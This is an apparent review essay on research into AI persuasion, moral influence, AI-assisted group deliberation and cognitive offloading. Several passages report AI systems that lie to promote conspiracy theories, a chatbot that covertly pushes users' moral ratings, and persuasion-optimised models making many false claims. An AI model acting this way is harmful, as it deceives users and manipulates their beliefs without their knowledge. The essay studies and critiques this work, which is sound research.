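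Deference to machines doesn't explain much of the change in people's beliefs. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research by Boissin and colleagues in which belief fell whether or not people knew they were talking to an AI. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, but those who distrusted it still shifted by more than ten points compared with the control group.

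Supplying facts may be only part of how these conversations work. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studied people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought it was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Talking with an AI reduced these beliefs compared with an unrelated chat or a fact sheet (d = 0.38). An analysis of the language suggested that the AI had encouraged critical thinking and caution as well as supplying facts. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, explains why it would help to act while a theory is still new. In 2020, false claims that phone masts spread the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks before anyone could stop them.

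Two months later, someone made a second attempt on Trump's life, and the people who had talked to the AI were half as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories about it. This result is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing better reasoning, because the AI had never mentioned the second attempt. But participants may simply have learned that the first attempt wasn't staged and concluded that the second probably wasn't either.

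In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One AI tailored its arguments to the information each person cited and another to the person's values, and the two worked equally well. Both also checked the person's claims, so the result fits the view that facts account for most of the persuasion.

### False evidence also persuades

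In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can talk people into false beliefs as easily as out of them. They had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The AI raised belief substantially as well as lowering it, and arguing against the theories was not consistently more effective than arguing for them. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative. People apparently respond to whatever looks like evidence, and they can't check a dozen claims during a short chat.

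The study also had some encouraging results. Correcting the false claims afterwards reversed their effect. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. The last two protections depend on whoever runs the AI rather than on the user's judgment.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked to AI models that argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a long, sympathetic exchange of experiences),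 did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Giving the AI information about the person added less than one point.

Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but instructions to use more claims also produced more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the errors is that a model asked for a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence and continues to make claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate.

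A company that rewarded a discussion tool for changing people's minds would therefore probably make it less truthful, even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. This is an example of the epistemic misalignment that worries Forethought.

Facts also help AI persuade voters. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues studied AI canvassers in the 2025 Canadian national election and Polish presidential election. According to Costello and colleagues, the canvassers became much less persuasive when they couldn't use factual claims. AI's ability to produce relevant facts quickly may also give it an advantage over skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive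 than the experts.

Changes in political opinions faded more than changes in conspiracy beliefs. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift in their political opinions. They may have heard opposing arguments in the meantime, whereas someone who has learned that a rod held up the flag on the Moon is unlikely to hear a rebuttal. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that people would sit through such conversations unpaid. A reflection assistant wouldn't have this problem, because its users choose to discuss the subject.

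### Shifting moral judgments

Some moral attitudes rest partly on facts. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that fact-based conversations also made participants more favourable towards Jews. But facts don't settle every moral question. For example, someone can know everything relevant about a manager who promotes an underperforming relative and still have to decide how wrong the promotion was.

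In an early experiment, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT gave conflicting advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice swayed participants even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. Two studies from April 2026 used whole conversations and tested people again two weeks later.

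Teng and colleagues ran the smaller study, in which a chatbot secretly pushed 53 people's ratings of how wrong various acts were towards the middle of a nine-point scale. Each participant discussed four acts with it, for five minutes each. The chatbot could make people stricter as well as more lenient. When it pushed for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. They report effects of d = 0.74 to 1.58 immediately afterwards and 1.04 to 2.07 after two weeks. If accurate, these effects are very large and grew after the conversations ended.

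Those values seem too high. The published averages and standard deviations give a d of roughly 0.45 for leniency and 0.95 for strictness immediately after the conversation, and about 0.53 and 0.95 two weeks later. These effects are still large for a five-minute conversation, but there is little sign that they grew, and the averages did not change significantly between the two later ratings. The strictness result is based on only 26 people, because many participants had no ratings below the midpoint for the chatbot to push up.

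The comparison conversations were about neutral subjects, such as whether people prefer dogs or cats. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the chatbot's pushing from the effect of spending five minutes thinking about the act. Someone who reconsiders an extreme rating may well think of something to say on the other side and move towards the middle without any help, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction too. A second chatbot that discussed the same acts without taking a side would have made a better comparison.

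The evidence that the change lasted is also weaker than it looks, because high ratings of acts that people had not discussed fell over the two weeks too. Some of the lasting leniency would probably have appeared without the discussions.

Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted. They rated an act, talked about it, and rated it again a few minutes later, which could have suggested to them that the conversation should change their rating. The similar ratings they gave the persuasive and neutral chatbots don't rule this out. People can like someone they know is trying to persuade them, and it is unclear what participants meant when they called a chat about cats convincing. Asking them what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

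Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The chatbot's overall effect on these ratings was small and had disappeared after two weeks. Perhaps people had only changed their number on the scale they had been discussing. Teng and colleagues' explanation is that punishment is a separate judgment, which the chatbot hadn't been told to change.

Much like a reflection assistant, the chatbot was instructed to act as a neutral ethics coach, ask for the user's reasons, avoid judging, and end each turn with a question. But if the user had rated an act as very wrong, the questions were to bring out the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure they were under, and if the user had rated it as hardly wrong, the harm and the alternatives the wrongdoer had ignored.

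### Two chatbots with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned as a utilitarian and the other as a deontologist, someone who thinks certain acts are wrong even when they would have better results. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without help.

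Counting how often people accept harm would not show why they accept it. Someone might start to care more about the benefits or become less troubled by the harm. Lyu and colleagues used a method called process dissociation to separate these. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a greater benefit, so the two theories disagree. In the other half, similar harm would bring too little benefit, so both theories reject it. Let i be the share of the first kind in which a person rejects the harm, and c the share of the second kind. The utilitarian score U and the deontological score D are then:

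U = c − i

D = i / (1 − U)

U measures how much a person's answers depend on the benefits, and D measures how often they reject harm when the benefits don't decide their answer. Suppose a man rejects harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where the benefit is too small to justify it and in six of the ten where the benefit is large. His U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and his D is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. After talking to the utilitarian chatbot, he still rejects harm in nine of the first group but in only three of the second. His U doubles to 0.6, while his D falls only to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the main change is that he gives more weight to benefits.

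Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory and left their score on the other theory about the same. Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontology (d = 0.90) and lower on utilitarianism (d = 0.98) than those who had talked to the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, these differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Judging by the average scores, people kept about 72% of the shift towards deontology and 81% of the shift towards utilitarianism.

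This is stronger evidence than the Hong Kong experiment. Both groups spent time thinking about the same dilemmas, so extra thought alone can't explain why their answers differed at the end. Lyu and colleagues also registered their plans before collecting data. But 34 of the 160 participants didn't finish, and the dilemmas were the same each time, so participants may partly have remembered their earlier answers. After 20 conversations with a chatbot that always reasoned the same way, many must also have realized which answers it favoured.

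The dilemmas were also artificial. In them, the harm is certain to bring about the stated result and there is no other option, although Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not believe this. The woman deciding about her father doesn't know how he would do in a care home, and she can look for alternatives. An argument that changes her answer to an artificial dilemma might have little effect on what she does about her father.

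The second study, which moved closer to real issues, assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The main result held up. Compared with the control group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological scores (d = 0.77) and the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores (d = 0.67). This time the deontological chatbot also lowered utilitarian scores.

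Participants then rated how willing they were to vote for 11 policies the chatbots had not mentioned. By making people more deontological, the deontological chatbot appeared to reduce their willingness to vote for each policy by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The policies, which included abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory vaccination and the death penalty, did not all belong to one political side. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules are reluctant to approve anything that might be wrong, while people who think about outcomes can disagree about what the outcomes will be.

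The policy result is less secure than the shift in scores. It comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case a person's deontological score. The study randomly assigned people to chatbots but not to deontological scores, so people with high scores may have disliked the policies for other reasons. The study also presented every policy as new, so participants may have become more cautious about change. Researchers could check this by asking half the participants about legalising euthanasia where it is banned, and the other half about banning it where it is legal.

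Two teams using different models, languages and measures have found moral shifts that were still present after two weeks, so the basic finding is unlikely to be a fluke. But the evidence that moral shifts last comes from fewer than 200 people, whereas the conspiracy experiments have included thousands and been repeated several times. Neither team tested anyone after more than about two weeks or studied a moral decision that a participant really had to make.

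### When is a changed mind a considered judgment?

A new opinion can last because a person has good reasons for it or because they never thought about the question again. Participants in these experiments also lacked some of the conditions that a considered judgment requires. Those who talked to the deontological chatbot heard the case for one theory 20 times and never heard a committed utilitarian's reply. In Hong Kong, participants didn't know that the chatbot was choosing its questions to push them one way.

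It is reasonable to move towards a view after hearing good arguments for it. But people who know they have heard only one side can allow for that, as jurors do after the prosecution's opening speech. If a chatbot seems neutral, its users have no reason to make that allowance. The theory that Lyu and colleagues' participants leaned towards two weeks later depended partly on which chatbot they had happened to get. Presumably, at least some would have reached different conclusions if they had talked to both chatbots.

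The conspiracy experiments provide better evidence about the role of reasons. Belief fell much less when the AI gave no facts, and it still fell when people knew the AI was meant to change their minds. When asked what had persuaded them, most people mentioned facts and logic, but this is weaker evidence because people can be wrong about what persuaded them. People can also follow an argument well and still be misled by a false premise, as the experiment on promoting conspiracy theories showed.

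Researchers could run the same kind of test on moral views. One chatbot would argue that the manager's conduct was less wrong than it seemed. Another, equally friendly, would say it disagreed with the participant but give no reasons. If both changed participants' ratings by the same amount, the reasons would not explain the change.

A more demanding test would withdraw a reason that the chatbot had given. Suppose a woman becomes more lenient towards the manager after the chatbot points out that his relative may have been ill. Two weeks later, the researchers tell her that the relative was healthy. If the possible illness was her reason, she should become stricter again. If her rating doesn't change, she either has another reason, which she should be able to state, or has kept the conclusion even though her reason for it is gone.

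Researchers could use new cases to test whether a participant understands a reason well enough to apply it. Several of the acts in the Hong Kong experiment involve favouritism, such as a manager promoting a relative, a judge taking a case in which his friend is the defendant, and a footballer passing only to his close friends. If a participant rated the manager at 8 and the footballer at 3, the chatbot would have made excuses for the manager and stressed the harm the footballer did. Her two ratings might have moved closer together, making her look more consistent without her having thought about favouritism. Researchers could ask her what makes favouritism wrong, then give her a new case, such as a teacher who gives extra lessons only to a neighbour's child, and check whether her answer follows from what she said.

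She should also be able to state the best objection to her new view. After learning what the chatbot was trying to do and hearing the other side, she should either keep the view or be able to give a reason for revising it. Passing these tests would show that she holds her view for reasons she understands, though not that the view is correct. Ratings on a nine-point scale can't show whether she understands her reasons.

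The experiments on moral views described here all used advice or arguments that favoured one side, so they provide little evidence of how a balanced conversation would affect people's views. CONSIDER, the Oxford prototype that argues against its users, would be well suited to testing this. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* is also relevant because its participants used an AI to reflect on a policy before discussing it with other people.

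A test of balanced conversation would need a different measure of success. If a fair chatbot discussed the manager with 100 people, 30 might become stricter, 30 more lenient, and 40 might keep their rating but understand it better. The average rating would hardly change, so by the standard of most persuasion experiments, the chatbot would have had almost no effect.

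## Does AI help groups deliberate better?

A fair conversation with an AI might change how people talk to someone who disagrees with them, even if it doesn't change their opinions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, published in October 2026 by Li, Qian and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT, tested this. The 1,173 Americans who completed the experiment discussed a policy in 391 groups of three, some of them after reflecting on it, and Li and colleagues scored the discussions.

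Each participant read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), letting police use live facial recognition in public, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to a chatbot, which Li and colleagues call an AI reflector, and some watched an unrelated video. The rest wrote answers to three questions: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason. Participants who had done the same activity then met in a text chat for ten minutes, without AI. Where possible, each group had at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy.

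The reflector has instructions to cover the same three questions, but in a natural conversation. Once a user has given one clear reason, it stops asking for more. It can ask how the policy would work in practice, step by step, which helps people notice what they can't explain. It can raise an opposing consideration, but not a string of objections, because those make people defensive. It keeps replies to two or three sentences, neither praises nor criticises any position, and spends the last two minutes summing up.

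One participant who supported the Medicaid rule told the reflector that health is the main source of wealth. The reflector asked how that fitted with making people work for their health care. The participant noticed that the argument seemed circular, since someone may need treatment before they can work, and later told the group that the rule might unfairly hurt people in poor health. Li and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it may have gone better than most.

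### Scoring the discussions

Steenbergen and colleagues devised the Discourse Quality Index for political debate in 2003. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people should settle public questions by giving one another reasons. Li and colleagues adapted it for online chat. A language model gave each relevant message points for seven features:

| Feature | Lowest score | Highest score |
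|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0: ignores what others said | 1: responds to it |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives two complete arguments |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to one group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good or the worst off |
| Respect for affected groups | 0: only negative | 2: says something positive |
| Respect for others' proposals | 0: only negative | 2: says something positive |
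| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: values them |
| Constructiveness | 0: makes no attempt to agree | 2: suggests a compromise on this policy |

"I'm against it" would score about 3, because a neutral message gets one point for content and one for each of the first two kinds of respect. Someone might instead write, "Fair point about the cost. But someone who loses cover over a missed form will get sicker and work less. Could we exempt anyone who's ill?" That would score about 11, because the writer responds to someone, gives one complete argument, values a counterargument and suggests a compromise.

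A group's score is the average over its messages. Groups that had used the AI reflector scored 0.23 points higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and 0.19 points higher than groups that had reflected in writing (d = 0.27). Written reflection made no detectable difference compared with the video. About 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50% expected by chance. The gain is small in absolute terms. A typical group sent about 20 relevant messages, so the gain adds up to roughly five points over a whole discussion, less than the gap between the two messages above.

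Li and colleagues found the benefit almost entirely in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start (d = 0.38 compared with the video). The 88 one-sided groups showed no sign of it (d = 0.04), but that estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be as large as in the divided groups. A smaller effect in one-sided groups would make sense, because people who agree have few counterarguments to respect. However, about three-quarters of the one-sided groups discussed public broadcasting, so the topic may explain part of the difference.

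One-sided discussion had a clearer effect on opinions. Views in one-sided groups became more extreme, moving from 2.08 to 2.39 on a scale where 3 is the furthest from neutral, while views in divided groups hardly became more extreme. Reflecting with the AI beforehand did not clearly prevent the shift in one-sided groups.

### A scorer that might favour its own style

The same model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores for phrasing that people had picked up from it.

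To check the scores, Li and colleagues had a different Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score every message again. The two models' group scores correlated at 0.88. They also had three people rate each of 108 messages. The human and Gemma totals correlated at 0.70, but were within one point of each other for only 48% of the messages. Agreement was good on whether a message gave reasons and almost absent on respect for affected groups, where most messages get the same score anyway.

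So the scores reflect something people also recognise. But a scorer can agree with people in general and still add a quarter of a point to messages from the AI groups. The human check covered only 36 messages from each condition, far too few to detect a bias of that size. Li and colleagues already have Gemini's score for every message, so they could easily check whether the AI groups still score higher using Gemini's scores. They report how closely the two models agree, but not that comparison. A better test would have people score several hundred whole discussions without knowing how the groups had prepared.

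### Thinking alone and arguing with others

The political philosopher Robert Goodin uses the term "deliberation within" for the way people take in information, weigh it, and imagine what others would say, all in their own heads. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that members of citizens' juries changed their minds more while gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussion. If that is typical, helping people reflect beforehand could be more useful than managing the meeting.

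Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved for argument, to help people justify themselves to others and judge what others say. In their account, someone reasoning alone tends to collect more reasons for what they already think because nobody is there to object. Groups do better because each member is good at finding faults in the others' arguments.

Some of the results fit Mercier and Sperber's theory. People who reflected in writing ended up with slightly more extreme views than people who watched the video (d = 0.14), although this was one of many comparisons and only just significant. They also rated their own understanding of the policy lower (d = 0.20), mainly because about 42% of them had admitted to gaps in their knowledge, compared with 22% of those who used the AI. This modesty didn't improve their discussions, so it is unlikely to be what helped the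 AI groups.

Other results fit Goodin. During the seven minutes, 30% of people using the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those writing and 17% of those watching the video. The video group then caught up by changing more during the discussion. By the end, all three groups had moved in the same direction by about the same amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. The AI seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway. That is fairly good evidence that the AI itself wasn't pushing people towards a position, at least on these policies.

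Attitudes to opponents followed a similar pattern. Just after reflecting, people who had used the AI rated their understanding of the other side's reasons about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale than either of the other groups did. They also reported more empathy than the people who had written (d = 0.15), but not clearly more than those who had watched the video. After the discussion, only the difference in empathy between the AI and writing groups was still significant, apparently because talking to an actual opponent had given the other groups most of the same benefit.

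Li and colleagues conclude that the two theories are compatible, and that an interactive AI can make private reflection productive. But people using the reflector aren't reasoning alone, because it responds to what they say and sometimes raises an opposing consideration. Mercier and Sperber think solitary reasoners lack this kind of help. Researchers could separate the theories by comparing this reflector with one that asks similar questions but never mentions the other side. If both worked equally well, imagining an opponent would be enough to make reflection productive.

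### Having an AI write the agreement

The reflector leaves before the discussion starts. The Habermas Machine replaces the discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a mediator that deals with each person privately and looks for a statement they can all endorse. It works like this:

1. About five people each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
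2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the best drafts. The participants rank these themselves.
4. Everyone writes a criticism of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

The voting rule helps compromises win. Suppose five people rank three drafts. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, so a rule that compares drafts in pairs picks B.

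The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator, after some training and with the promise of a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time, a modest advantage over an amateur. The machine's statements were longer (126 words to 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly once the analysis allowed for length. Tessler and colleagues emphasize speed more, since the machine took seconds and the human mediators took minutes.

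The process also brought opinions closer together. In the first main set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change, so the drafting seems to matter. But people in those groups couldn't reply to one another either, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine reduces division more than a conversation would.

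Tessler and colleagues found that a system built to win approval did not ignore minorities. They estimated that minority views had a weight of 29% in the wording of the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, while people in the minority made up 29% of members on average. The weight probably rose because people in the minority wrote more of the criticism.

Most of the participants came from an online recruitment platform, but for a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023, Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity and other respects. After three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of prisoners had risen from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit hadn't changed. Slanted statements did not appear to explain the shifts. But every group used the machine, so some of the change may have come from spending time on the questions. The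 assembly also left out the expert evidence that such assemblies normally hear.

Several critics think agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández's point that choosing what the system optimises already means choosing what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, for example that everyone accepts one point and disputes another. It can, but they trained the machine to produce statements that people would endorse, and people may prefer a statement that makes them sound more united than they are.

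*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine also gives participants no information, on the assumption that they are already informed. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that people could learn to misstate their opinions to shift the result, and that people who never meet may not build the trust needed to carry out what they agreed. Suppose the woman deciding about her father used the machine with her brother, and both approved a statement that their father's safety and wishes matter equally. They would still have to decide who visits him on Sundays, and neither would have heard the other's worries first-hand.

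The uses that Tessler and colleagues discuss, such as drafting party platforms, are still proposals. One is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then repeat the process with groups of tables. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that the machine still needs people to read, write and come back, so it delegates the deliberation to AI representatives. This saves people time, but they no longer do the deliberating themselves, which Goodin, Mercier and Sperber all think improves people's reasoning.

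Some designs fall between preparing people and writing for them. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested an assistant that suggested rewordings during divisive political chats. When one person had it, their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, though neither changed their policy positions. The idea of an AI reflector comes from *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), in which Revel and Pénigaud combine reflective questioning with a written synthesis of what people think. Li and colleagues, including Revel, tested only the questioning.

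### From better discussion to better decisions

The groups in Li and colleagues' study were strangers who typed to each other for ten minutes. They didn't have to decide anything, and nobody contacted them later. A group can also exchange excellent reasons and still choose badly because nobody mentioned a decisive fact.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates, a task with a right answer. Everyone knew four facts about each candidate, and each member privately knew two more. From their own information alone, each member would have favoured a different candidate, so they had to pool what they knew. In some groups, an AI that didn't know the facts about the candidates followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt quiet members, or argue against a hasty consensus.

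All three members chose the right candidate in 33% of the 46 unaided groups and 57% of the 92 groups with AI. This is much stronger evidence of better decisions than a discourse score, but Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if it was unanimous, and the AI made groups far more likely to be unanimous at all. Some of the gain may therefore come from winning over the third member of groups in which two already favoured the right candidate. In half of the AI groups, the AI messaged members privately. These groups revealed hardly more private facts about the best candidate than unaided groups (1.9 of a possible six, compared with 1.7), yet they did just as well as groups where the AI addressed everyone, which revealed 2.3. Córdova and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which AI facilitation got people to share more information without reliably improving their decisions.

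A facilitator's influence is harder to judge when there is no right answer. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, though it was already so high that it had little room to rise. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard, but turns were shared no more equally than before.

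The facilitators also changed where the money went. In groups that used one of them, the share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups without AI. Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, but the transcripts suggest that the AI kept restating the splits people proposed, including unusual ones, which may have made them seem more legitimate. Repeating what one member has said could help in the hiring task by bringing out the fact that settles the question, but when people are dividing money between good causes, it can give one person's odd suggestion more weight than anyone intended.

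## Does relying on AI weaken people's own reasoning?

Most of the people in these group experiments used an AI once, for a few minutes. Someone who consults one every day might gradually become worse at reasoning without it. Psychologists call handing a mental task to an external aid, such as a calculator or a shopping list, "cognitive offloading". Offloading can make people lose a skill they already have or stop beginners from acquiring one, and the best evidence so far is about beginners.

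### Learning with AI, then working without it

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots in about fifty mathematics classes at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like the ChatGPT of 2023. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer.

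The first row below gives the average scores in classes without a chatbot. The other two rows give those averages plus the estimated effect of each chatbot.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores but lowered exam scores by about a sixth. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores.

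GPT Base more likely did harm because students used it as a "crutch" and never worked through the problems than because it taught them mistakes. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so they could check whether students did especially badly on exam problems matching those GPT Base tended to get wrong. Its logic errors clearly lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems, although its arithmetic errors may have had a small effect.

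Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam.

GPT Tutor was also given the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so the trial can't show that withholding answers explains the whole difference in results. The exam also came straight after the practice. A student who copied answers during practice missed a chance to learn, but did not necessarily become worse at mathematics.

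In a better-controlled version of Liu and colleagues' experiments on fractions, people who had used AI scored six percentage points lower than the control group when they worked without it. The 61% who said they had mainly got answers from the AI solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. These groups had done about equally well on a short test at the start.

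But people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the control group, even though neither group had practised with AI. These non-users were probably more motivated or more able than average in ways the short test did not measure. A similar difference could explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so Liu and colleagues used skipping as a measure of giving up. In their first experiment, people who had lost access to the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the control group. In the better-controlled version, they skipped 10%, compared with 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. A third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. People who had used AI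 got 76% of the final questions right, compared with 89% for the control group (d = 0.42), and skipped 8%, compared with 1%.

In Liu and colleagues' study, the AI disappeared without warning, and participants' pay didn't depend on their answers. Some may have skipped problems out of annoyance and might have worked normally the next day. The study tested everyone immediately, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting declines in undergraduates' performance after coursework with ChatGPT.

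Other studies suggest that AI can help people learn if it doesn't do the task for them. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the difference in learning between the ChatGPT and tutor groups was not significant. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly concludes that AI can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if the program's rules stop it from supplying answers.

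### The steps a person skips

One of Liu and colleagues' harder examples was (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). Someone solving it alone has to see that the brackets come first, find common denominators to get 7/12 and 7/10, and multiply these to get 49/120. A careful person might also check that the answer, about 0.4, is plausible, since 7/12 is a little over half and 7/10 is 0.7. Someone who types "answer?" to an AI gets 49/120 without doing any of this. A hint such as "What number do 6 and 4 both divide into?" helps with part of one step and leaves the rest to the person.

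People can skip steps in moral reasoning too. Suppose the woman deciding about her father asks an AI whether to accept the care home's offer of a room, and it says yes and gives three good reasons. She can still examine the reasons, but agreeing with a reason is easier than thinking of one. She no longer has to recall what her father has said about care homes, separate his fears from hers, or look for the case against moving him. If the AI asks what would change her mind, she has to search her own memory and values, and she may discover that she doesn't have an answer.

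*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this difference. In the study, 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some had no help, some read an AI's explanation, and some read the same kind of information phrased as a question. For the statement "Crime rose after the refugees arrived, so the refugees caused it," the explanation might be that one event can follow another without being caused by it, and the question might be "If crime rose after the refugees arrived, does it follow that they caused it?"

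People who got questions from the AI spotted more of the flawed statements than either of the other groups, even though the explanations were always correct. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, they also became more interested in checking other sources. But people were tested with the AI's help, so the results don't show whether they would spot more bad arguments once the questions stopped. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique to designers but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, so designers should test them on their own users.

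An AI that asks people questions also does some of their thinking, because it chooses the questions. The daughter's hardest step may be noticing that nobody has asked her father what he wants, and an AI that raises this has done that step for her. After a year with such a tool, she might be better at answering good questions but no better at thinking of them. Researchers could test for this by giving former users a new problem and counting the useful questions they raise unprompted.

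Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up more easily after using AI. First, people used to getting answers in seconds may find several minutes of work unusually hard, so they offload more to AI, which makes unaided work feel harder still. Second, people who rarely struggle with a problem don't find out what they can manage alone. Similarly, someone used to instant verdicts might think something is wrong if they are still undecided about a parent's care after an hour, though an hour is not long for such a decision.

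### Surveys and brain recordings

Surveys cover a wider range of thinking than these trials, but they can't show that AI caused what they find. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people, who said whether they had thought critically each time. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. Many also said their effort had shifted away from gathering information and drafting, and towards checking the AI's output and fitting it to the job.

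Confidence in AI may make people careless, or people may trust AI most with routine work, which needs little thought. Lee and colleagues controlled for the type of task, but tasks of the same type can differ greatly in importance. They also point out that someone who uses an AI's draft unchanged may have thought carefully before deciding not to edit it.

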